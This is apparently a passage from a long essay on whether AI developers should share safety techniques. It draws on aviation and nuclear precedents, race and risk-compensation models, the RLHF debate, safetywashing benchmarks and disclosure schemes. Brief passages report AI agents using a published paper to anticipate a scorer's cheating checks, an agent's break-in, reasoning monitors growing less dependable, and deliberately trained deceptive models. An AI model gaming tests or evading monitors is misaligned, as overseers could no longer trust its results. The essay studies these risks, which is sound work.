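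Individual cases show more clearly how sharing helps. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway by mistake and reported it. Because they talked freely to investigators, the FAA learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, which could have misled the next crew as well. In another case, voluntary reports revealed that a system airlines had installed to warn pilots when they fly too close to the ground sometimes gave false alarms. Pilots were starting to ignore it, a pattern nobody could have seen from a single cockpit. ASIAS found what was causing the false alarms, and the safety team made changes that reduced them.

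People reported these things because they had little to fear. The FAA doesn't punish crews for honest mistakes they report, though it can still take legal action over reckless behaviour. ASIAS guarantees that it will use sensitive data only to improve safety. It began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators. Inspectors also check whether airlines have considered the risks found in the shared data. Only a protected group sees the raw reports, but the lessons can reach everyone who flies.

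Safety data reduces risk only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB, the independent board that investigates American air accidents, says in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters there but failed to analyse it sufficiently or act in time. The army took only a limited part in safety reporting, so its staff missed the pattern. The airliner's passengers depended on an operator largely outside that system, much as the careful developers in the example depend on the holdout.

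AI has few of the supports that help aviation share safety information. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), AI incident databases lack specialist investigators and draw on media reports, which critics say give developers too little detail to avoid repeating a mistake. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses a proposal to separate the reporting of AI incidents from legal liability and to set up independent investigators. It warns that otherwise companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them. Self-driving cars are a discouraging precedent. According to *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), work on sharing their safety data has concentrated on technical tools and often neglected the rules and organisation that made sharing work in aviation. Self-driving car companies also worry that sharing data would help their competitors.

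AI developers now have plenty of near misses to share, and have begun to publish some. But a company that reports a break-in by its own agent may give the victim's lawyers evidence against it. If companies will report candidly only in confidence, a trusted body could collect the full reports and publish the lessons and fixes.

### Safer rivals in the nuclear industry

Countries have occasionally wanted even their enemies to have better safety technology. During the Cold War, the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) uses this case to argue that the United States might again protect itself by making a competitor safer. It adds that past contact between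 technical experts can be critical to later cooperation.

Some methods for controlling an AI system also make it more capable, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. RAND therefore thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation with China and discuss risk management or incident reporting instead. The American steps towards an incident hotline with China in September 2026 fit that advice.

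After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear plant owners realised they were "hostages of each other", because one more bad accident could ruin all their businesses. So they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, collects good practices and gives operators report cards. Trout considers it an unusually successful case of self-regulation.

The institute had help from an insurer and a regulator, however. Plant owners need to belong to the institute to buy insurance from the industry's mutual insurer, and the inspections affect their premiums. A federal regulator can revoke a plant's licence. In one case, the institute got two senior executives removed by leaking damaging information about their company to that regulator.

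Trout thinks frontier AI companies share a reputation in the same way, and that one careless company could set back the whole industry. The meetings promised in the White House Accord are a start, but they aren't backed by a licence that a regulator could take away. A company that expects to win the race outright may also care less about the industry's reputation than a utility that plans to run the same plant for decades.

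### When has a technique worked?

Karnofsky wanted developers to share safety techniques that had worked. AI models keep changing, so a technique that makes today's model behave well may fail on a stronger one. Sharing a seat belt design seems more straightforward, because a collision at a given speed is much the same from one decade to the next.

A safety technique's popularity doesn't settle whether it lowers risk, as the dispute over RLHF shows. Trout notes that many experts doubt that refining established methods will be enough as systems grow more capable, and that some want designs that developers could mathematically prove safe.

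Monitoring a model's written reasoning can still catch misconduct, but the UK AI Security Institute found that it is becoming less dependable. If a paper recommends this monitoring without reporting this decline, readers might rely on the technique for too long.

Researchers can test a safety technique by deliberately training a model to deceive people or pursue harmful aims, then checking whether the technique detects or removes the fault. They know the fault is there, so if a detection technique finds nothing, it has failed. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that such experiments have made much alignment research measurable. But a fault that researchers put in on purpose may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

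A developer could reasonably say that a technique has worked if it reduced a specific failure in particular models by a stated amount, with stated trade-offs, and if people outside the company tried to make the technique fail and still reproduced the result. When a much stronger model arrives, developers should stop relying on the claim until someone has repeated the tests. Users also need somewhere to report failures, as pilots had for the false ground warnings.

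If all developers rely on the same technique, they are all exposed if it stops working. Suppose the technique in the five-developer example has a 10 per cent chance of failing for all five companies at once on the next generation of models. Their total risk is then about 6.3 per cent instead of 4.9 per cent. That is still far better than the 18.5 per cent they would face without the technique, but only if trusting it hasn't made them more reckless.

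## Can sharing safety techniques lead developers to take more risk?

Drivers with better brakes may follow the car in front more closely. Economists use the term "risk compensation" for this tendency to take more risk when a safety measure makes an activity less dangerous. If AI developers behave the same way, every company could adopt a published safety technique that works without making a disaster less likely.

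### When extra speed cancels a safety gain

Let h be the danger per unit of speed and x the speed that developers choose. Speed here can mean anything that gets a developer ahead at the price of more risk, such as shorter testing or more freedom for AI agents. Developers may choose a different speed when the danger changes, so x depends on h, and total risk is roughly

R = h · x(h)

Suppose developers start at a speed of 1 and a danger of 10 per cent. A new technique then halves the danger to 5 per cent. Total risk depends on how they respond:

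| Developers' response | Speed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| They don't speed up | 1 | 5% |
| They speed up by half | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| They double their speed | 2 | 10% |
| They more than double it | 2.2 | 11% |

The elasticity of speed, ε, is the percentage by which speed rises when danger falls by 1 per cent. In symbols, ε = −(h/x) · (dx/dh), and differentiating R gives

dR/dh = x · (1 − ε)

If ε is below 1, the technique lowers total risk. At exactly 1, the extra speed cancels the reduction, and above 1, total risk rises. In the table, a 50% increase in speed corresponds to an average elasticity of about 0.58, and an increase to 2.2 times the original speed corresponds to about 1.14.

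The elasticity depends partly on what a developer tries to hold constant. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a company that will give up only a certain amount of usefulness for safety. A better technique gives this company more safety for the same sacrifice, so it has no reason to speed up. But a company that aims for a fixed level of risk would use the whole improvement to go faster, so its elasticity is 1. Responsible scaling policies partly resemble this second approach, since they let a company move on to a more capable model once its protections are good enough.

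The response can be even stronger when a company is deciding whether to release a system at all. Suppose a company won't release any system with more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and its newest system has a 15 per cent chance. A published technique lowers this to 8 per cent, so the company releases the system. The public now faces an 8 per cent risk instead of none, unless a less careful rival would have released something similar anyway.

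### The breakthrough that changes nothing

Robert Trager, a political scientist, and four co-authors built a model of this problem. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version of the model with a hypothetical puzzle. Researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, but several years later the systems in use are just as risky as before.

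In the model, a curve shows the best performance each company can get at each level of safety. The breakthrough makes every level of performance safer. Competing companies then move along the curve towards higher performance, which can use up the entire safety gain. Modeling Cooperation says that risk compensation usually reduces the benefit of safety measures such as seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it, but that competition gives AI companies an extra reason to take risks.

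Companies can convert extra safety into performance only up to a point, called the performance boundary in the model, where more performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Any improvement in safety techniques therefore lowers the risk from a company already at the boundary. A fairly careful company has more room to increase performance, so a small improvement may not lower its risk, and only a large one is sure to. If this is right, safety techniques do the most good when reckless developers use them, which supports sharing them with everyone. However, the model assumes that safety research doesn't move the boundary.

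It can also produce a case where total risk rises, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this case highly unlikely in practice.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much companies might speed up, using a model of three companies that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would wipe out all three. In the main scenario, the companies put half their computing power into capability research and have a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

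If safety research became 25 per cent more productive, that risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if the companies kept the same speed. But they respond by raising capability research from 50 to 61 per cent of their computing power, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements Gan tested, this response cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the reduction in risk, so most of the benefit survives under these assumptions. The 75 per cent comes from the AI Futures Project's judgement rather than from data, and Gan chose how much an early arrival matters so that the companies would start at 50 per cent.

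### Does it help to know how close a rival is?

How fast a developer goes also depends on what it believes about its competitors. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman showed that knowing more about competitors can make a race more dangerous. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) describes the 2016 model. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the best performance always wins and uses the technology, which succeeds with probability equal to the winner's s. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally. *Enmity* is how much a team minds a rival winning safely. A team with complete enmity minds this as much as a disaster.

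Take two complete enemies whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. In equilibrium, meaning that neither team could do better by changing its choice alone, the risk depends on what they know:

- Neither team knows any capability, including its own. Both choose full safety, and there is no risk.
- Each team knows only its own capability. It chooses a level of safety equal to half of it, and the average risk is 33 per cent.
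- Both teams know both capabilities. The leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead, because its enemy would give up nearly all safety to win. The average risk is 42 per cent.

A leader who is ahead by 0.1 would therefore have a 90 per cent chance of causing a disaster. This is an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. The pattern doesn't always hold even in the model, but according to Emery and colleagues it holds for a large range of settings when the teams are rivalrous enough.

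Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, doubt that the better performer always wins. Research involves luck, and a team that is behind sometimes makes the discovery first. They keep two competitors, here states, but give state i this chance of beating state j, where k is performance:

e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*, or how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. At m = 0, each developer has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win, as in the 2016 model.

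Greater decisiveness (m) makes cutting corners more tempting. If two complete enemies know that they are equally capable, the equations imply that each will choose a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1. They take no risk when m is 2 or less, a 50 per cent risk when m is 4, and an 80 per cent risk when m is 10. When luck matters a great deal, cutting corners adds a lot of danger and only slightly improves a state's odds of winning.

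Revealing capabilities reduces competition between states that turn out to be far apart, but leads states that turn out to be close to cut back on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when decisiveness is high. States that know only their own capability may keep taking risks in a race that isn't close. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

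Whether AI companies should reveal how capable their systems are therefore depends partly on how decisive the race between them is. If the first company to automate AI research could never lose its lead, a small advantage might decide the race, and news that it was close would be dangerous. If competitors can catch up within months and customers switch easily, openness looks safer. In their summary of the research, the three researchers note that leading AI companies have published results about capabilities and still invested significantly in safety, which the 2016 model wouldn't predict. But they warn against trusting any one model too much, including theirs.

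### When safety is a group effort

In both versions above, all the risk comes from the winner, but a company that loses the race can also cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues therefore let overall safety be a weighted average of every competitor's safety. With two competitors, it is γ times the winner's safety plus (1 − γ) times the loser's.

This creates a moral hazard, because each competitor bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. For two equally capable enemies, safety falls from 2/m to 2γ/m. If m is 4 and the winner and loser count equally (γ = 1/2), the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

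There is also an opposing effect, since a weak competitor has more reason to be careful if its choices matter even when it loses. The researchers write in their summary that the moral hazard is stronger, and they suggest that policymakers worried about disasters caused by losers should pay more attention to the most capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. A published technique reaches the leader anyway, so this advice is mainly about where to direct extra help, such as engineers who can make the technique work.

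Helping a careful developer can reduce safety, however, if it makes the race closer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) finds that giving one developer cheaper computing power usually improves overall safety if that developer is much more worried about safety than its competitors, but often reduces it if the developer is only somewhat more worried. A large enough subsidy can make the chance of a disaster arbitrarily small, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. Computing power isn't a safety technique, but the result suggests that private sharing among companies that consider themselves slightly more responsible than the rest could also reduce safety.

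### Trading technology for restraint

A leader could also use what it knows to persuade a competitor to leave the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that build up knowledge over time and see each other's actions. Research brings immediate benefits, but some discoveries cause accidents that hurt both sides, and whoever first reaches transformative AI gains a great advantage. The leader offers to share some discoveries it has already tested if the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous technology.

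Such a bargain can fail if the gap between the two developers is too small, because the laggard won't give up a good chance of winning for a share of the leader's discoveries. It can also fail if the gap is too large, because a leader that isn't afraid of being overtaken has little reason to share. When the rewards for coming first are high, the two sides may be able to avoid a race only if the gap is somewhere in between.

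Money wouldn't work as well as shared technology. If the leader paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it could stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its promise. Stafford and Trager find that such deals can last even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

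Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power in return for not building a bomb. About 40 countries could build one, but only nine have. Security guarantees from allies also helped keep that number low. Critics worry that the civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

This bargain differs from Karnofsky's proposal because the leader trades technology that makes its competitor more capable, which he wanted developers to be careful with, and can trade only what it hasn't already published. A company that gives a safety technique to everyone can't also offer it to one rival in exchange for slowing down. That would be a reason to withhold techniques if such deals were likely, but withholding them would leave every other developer without the protection while the two sides negotiated.

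### Can fear of disaster slow a race?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time, and a safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparedness, advances at a fixed fraction g of full racing speed. A disaster that would end both companies' profits is possible only when at least one company is above the threshold.

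In the model, the companies race when the danger is low and pace themselves when it is high. In between, they may do either, depending on what each expects the other to do. A safety technique therefore favours pacing if it makes the threshold advance faster, but favours racing if it only makes crossing the threshold less deadly.

Two evenly matched companies at the threshold do at least as well by pacing as by racing if the effective danger of racing is at least

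(1 − g) · (α − β)

where α is the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. Suppose α − β is 10 per cent a year and safety advances at half of racing speed. Pacing then pays if racing carries a danger of at least 5 per cent a year. A technique that cut the danger from 6 to 4 per cent would make racing more profitable, and the companies might exchange no risk at all for a risk of 4 per cent a year. But if safety also began to advance at four fifths of racing speed, the limit would drop to 2 per cent and pacing would still pay.

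Each company might still try to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new systems until they deploy them, because a company that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. This is a reason to tell the public how capable unreleased systems are, but not how they work.

A large enough shared danger restrains these companies, but not all companies. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which companies deploy AI as fast as they can even though they expect to be worse off for it. In that paper, the winner gets a substantial prize and everyone else gets little, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies keep earning profits when they are behind. Publishing proof of the danger might not slow anyone down in a race for that kind of prize.

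The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of companies grows, they shift resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, they race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that staying out wouldn't protect a company from a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Her team also finds that if one company convincingly commits to more caution, its competitors should slow down as well.

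Gan finds a weaker response. In a close race between N companies, if one shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each company would have without it, and speed up when it is worth less. With three companies, the threshold is three times, which is exactly the size of the prize in the main scenario, so a little restraint has no effect on the others. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This is about 27 per cent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three.

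One of Gan's results is a direct argument against withholding capability research. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. But one cautious company can't bring this about by itself, because the result requires every company to publish everything immediately. The result also leaves out foreign competitors, who would read the findings too.

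Sharing could also increase risk in a less obvious way, by making AI systems more alike. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that decide whether to deploy a system now or spend more time testing it. Premature deployment becomes more likely when their technologies are similar, because if one system is safe, the other probably is too, and a company that waited has lost customers for nothing. Similarity can also have the opposite effect, since a company may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's experience.

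### When safety research also advances capability

Safety techniques can speed up AI development by changing what developers choose to do, but some safety research also speeds it up directly. If a technique cuts the danger per unit of speed by 20 per cent but makes development 25 per cent faster, total risk stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), even if the developer is as cautious as before.

A companion paper, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines how much this spillover matters to a regulator who must decide how one company divides its computing power before knowing how safety research works. It considers 13 ways the research might work. In the ten without spillover, and with a modest limit on what customers can lose, the best fixed rule keeps risk within 0.15 percentage points of the lowest level a fully informed regulator could achieve with a rule of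 that kind. With spillover, the gap can reach 5.9 points.

The regulator does worse in that case because it chooses too little safety. When safety work also advances capability, customers lose less and delays are shorter, so an informed regulator would choose even more safety. Learning in advance whether this spillover exists would remove the 5.9-point loss, but learning whether safety research is unusually unproductive wouldn't reduce it. The model has no competitors, though, and a company in a race could use the spillover to move faster instead of adding safety. A developer that publishes a technique could help by reporting how it affected the AI model's capabilities as well as its safety.

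### Testing the models

Researchers have begun to study how people play simplified races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which each company repeatedly chooses between a safe step, which costs money and moves it forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The leader wins a prize, but every unsafe step increases the chance that it will lose everything. Frontier language models played more extreme strategies than people did, so they may be a poor substitute for human subjects.

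*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind made people more likely to choose unsafe development. This finding came from exploratory analysis, not a preregistered test. The danger in the game also threatened only the company that took the risk, so the experiment can't test how people treat a shared catastrophe. But it used three levels of maximum risk, and comparing how often people chose the unsafe step at each level would give a rough estimate of the elasticity.

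The most direct test with real companies would be to record what each one does before and after it adopts a technique, including how long it tests a model, how much computing power it puts into capability research and how much freedom it gives its agents. If early adopters speed up more than late adopters, that would be evidence of risk compensation, though fast-moving companies might also be the first to adopt the technique. To estimate decisiveness, researchers could look at how long technical leads last and how many customers move to the leader.

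Much of this information doesn't exist yet. Anthropic estimates that about 6 per cent of its research computing power goes to safety, but Gan notes that this figure relies on staff's best efforts to label a single week's work. Evaluators who now have employee-like access to some companies could keep better records, starting before the next important technique comes out.

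## Which safety information also helps rivals or wrongdoers, and how can it be sorted?

As Karnofsky expected, safety information is often dual-use, and this can happen in at least three ways. A safety technique can make a model more useful and easier to sell. It can also work just as well for an owner with bad aims. A description of what a model can do, or how its developer guards it, can help a wrongdoer decide what to try.

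### When a safety technique sells the product

The longest-running argument is about RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers Paul Christiano spoke to thought human judgements were too expensive for this to be practical. He wanted to show it could work so that researchers could move on to the harder problems it leaves unsolved, such as how to judge answers that people can't easily check.

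Christiano (2023) defended that decision in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, about two months after ChatGPT came out. He argues that most fields advance by solving one real problem at a time, and that few people will work on a speculative flaw in a method nobody has built. The same ingredients also go into more ambitious proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge.

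He doesn't think the work sped up AI very much. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to accelerate it. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, he says, and somebody else would have developed RLHF anyway. He also expects that faster progress later would partly make up for slower progress now, when investors realised what they had missed. His "wild" guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

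A critic whom Christiano calls Oliver found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. Oliver thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, no other company focused on capabilities had set up RLHF by then. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it much easier to use, and because people hadn't realized how good language models had become. He thought they would probably have realized this anyway when GPT-4 was released.

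In the discussion under Christiano's post, he and a critic disagreed less than they seemed to. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the increase might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought this money would matter three to five times as much as ordinary AI spending, because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. If the effect is proportional, human-level AI would arrive roughly 3 to 10 weeks sooner. The critic also saw a small chance of a much larger effect on the race between companies, which an estimate in weeks doesn't capture.

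No one can test directly what would have happened in 2022 without RLHF. The commenters tried comparing two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT, one trained on examples of good answers and the other with RLHF, but the models may have differed in other ways too. The critic later pointed to Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the critic thought behaved too badly to be commercially viable. One outside guess was that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, Sydney is decent evidence for the critic's view, and it also shows why safety is so hard to separate from commercial value. Customers don't want a chatbot that threatens them, so improving its behaviour makes it both safer and more valuable.

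Another commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did nothing for safety, and if they wouldn't have, he was responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, has its own effects, and that a harmful side effect has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, but it means anyone publishing such a technique has to estimate both the harm and the benefits.

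Christiano doesn't count all research on RLHF as safety research. He thinks each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure, such as a model not telling its users something it knows. Whether a project has such an argument is a better criterion than the name of the team that did the work.

### Do safety scores just measure capability?

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether common safety benchmarks can separate safety from capability, as a developer might hope. The title refers to presenting an improvement in general capability as an improvement in safety.

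The researchers first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The score is the first principal component of the results, which is the weighted combination that captures the most variation between the models, in this case about 71 per cent. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety benchmark.

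| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives conversational answers that people should like | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as approving loans | 0.33 |
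| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in story games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are hardly distinct from capability tests. A company that trained a bigger model could report progress on all four without having done any safety research. The more capable models were worse at resisting sycophancy, however, so a technique that reduces it goes against the usual trend.

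These correlations compare different models, so they can't show whether a particular technique makes a model more capable. A stronger model may do better on TruthfulQA because it knows more, but a developer could also teach a model to repeat fewer myths without teaching it anything else. Ren and colleagues discuss a similar case, the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's stated confidence. It correlates almost perfectly with general accuracy across models, but it can still be a fair way to compare techniques for improving one model's confidence estimates.

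Later studies suggest that the benchmarks have further problems. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for their main analysis. Safety benchmarks that supposedly measure the same thing often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly linked to capability tests than to one another, although the link was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. One popular bias test seems to measure reasoning, because the correct answer is often that the passage doesn't give enough information.

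Refusal was an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A technique that only makes a model refuse more often is therefore unlikely to make it more capable, but rivals won't be eager to copy it.

How closely a safety benchmark tracks general knowledge can also depend on which score is used. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The benchmark's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a standard knowledge test, while the share of harmless records that models correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would get a better headline score than five of the 21 models tested.

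So a developer can't show that a technique has no capability benefits by pointing to a benchmark with "safety" in its name. It would learn more by training the same model with and without the technique and testing both versions for safety and capability. Even that could miss a commercial benefit like the one people attribute to RLHF, since a model may sell better without being more capable.

### The same controls under a different owner

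A technique for making a model obey its developer works whether the developer's wishes are good or bad. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. Ball and Hackemann reserve the word "misuse" for controls that violate internationally recognised human rights, or that serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see or challenge what has happened. Their concern doesn't extend to every disputed rule on hate speech.

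They describe three points at which an owner can control a model:

- Filtering the training data can keep a fact or viewpoint out of the model altogether. This needs a great deal of money and computing power, but has the deepest effect.
- Further training can teach the model to refuse certain subjects or favour certain opinions. It costs less, and other people can sometimes undo it.
- Hidden instructions and filters can control a finished model while people use it. They are cheap and quick to change, but they leave the model's knowledge untouched.

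China provides examples of all three. Its companies filter out material that conflicts with official values, and its internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Journalists watched a Chinese chatbot write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model. Grok's political tone soon shifted, apparently because of changes to its hidden instructions.

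These cases show that owners already misuse such controls, but they are weaker evidence that publishing more alignment research makes the problem much worse. A chatbot's owner can give it hidden instructions without reading a paper, and a government can ban foreign models, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. New research probably matters more for making the controls precise. A filter that can tell a weapon recipe from a chemistry lesson benefits everyone, but the same progress could help a censor remove criticism of the government while leaving harmless political talk alone.

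Ball and Hackemann want alignment research to continue, because they think powerful systems will be dangerous without it. They recommend independent audits, tests that can detect suppressed information without the developer's help, and enough competing models that users can switch. Secrecy wouldn't achieve any of these. A developer that publishes a better control method could also publish a way to detect its misuse.

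### What a description of danger gives away

Evaluators often look for ways to bring out a model's best performance so they can learn the most it can do. Those methods may also be useful to anyone else who has the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to think step by step. This helps evaluators, but it also greatly improved performance on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability can also help someone trying to create that ability measure their progress.

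Descriptions of safeguards have a similar problem. Other developers can't copy or improve a filter without knowing roughly how it works, and customers need to know how often it fails. But an exact account of what it misses would most help someone trying to get past it. AI systems may also read these descriptions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used the paper about their test to guess how the scorer would check for cheating. A developer that publishes details of its monitoring should assume that future models may learn them.

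### Ways of sorting

The simplest scheme sorts information by subject. A developer could be open about its safety measures and goals, but more careful with source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities. Sharing those could help rivals catch up just as advanced AI arrives, when the leading company might otherwise have time for safety methods that slow it down. This is a sensible starting point, but RLHF is hard to place because it was both a safety measure and a scientific result.

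Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), ask whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. That depends on whether the attackers would have learned the information anyway, and whether defenders can act on it. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders because the manufacturer can fix it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming the same for AI research. A developer may be able to repair a filter in a few days, but there is no comparable fix when the weakness is that people are easy to persuade.

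Bucknall and colleagues consider a harder audience, namely governments that are rivals. They rate four areas of safety work by how likely cooperation is to cause each of four problems:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
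| Ways to verify claims about AI | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared research infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are relatively safe to share because they mostly record common knowledge. They include standards for reporting incidents, and standards for securing model weights that don't reveal any company's own defences. Verification can confirm a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, without revealing anything else about the model. But a rival could hide a back door in a jointly built verification system, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing it in the open and paying people to find flaws.

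The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they vary within each area. For example, testing whether a model gives biased answers exposes fewer secrets than testing whether it could attack a power grid, and a standard for incident reports reveals less than the reports themselves.

Other schemes concentrate on how much to release. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, wants researchers to separate the evidence for a safety claim from the means of reproducing a dangerous capability. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial results without explaining how to manufacture the drug. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure:

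- Researchers publish their code, data, tests and overall results.
- They publish most of this, but remove sensitive prompts, weights or details of attacks.
- They give the sensitive material only to approved outsiders, who can try to reproduce or break the result.
- They announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it back, then release it once the risk has fallen.

Karnofsky uses three levels to set who should receive information, and Navaie adds a procedure for deciding. A committee that includes outsiders would record who might misuse the material and how, the likelihood and severity of the harm, whether removing some details would help, which level applies, and when to reconsider. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld and name the people responsible. Anyone could challenge the decision, and a second committee with at least half new members would then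 review it.

This would make it harder for a company to hide an embarrassing result by calling it dangerous. Outside checks seem rare. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim.

One rule looks risky, though. If any part of the committee's form is missing, the committee is supposed to refuse permission to withhold the material. For most research, this encourages openness, which is good. But it would be better to keep the most dangerous material restricted until someone finishes the form, because the committee can still publish it later but can't take it back once it's public.

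### Calculating the net gain

Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks of sharing without estimating the benefits, and Navaie's form also concentrates on harm. A developer needs to compare the two for each person or organisation that would receive the information. Let *a* be the chance that a recipient adopts the safety measure, *b* the risk this would remove, and *c* the risk that the recipient adds by having the information at all. The net gain is

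a·b − c

Both b and c are in percentage points of catastrophic risk, and they should include the effect of any change in how fast developers race. To compare policies, the developer adds up the net gains for everyone each policy would reach, counting secrecy as zero.

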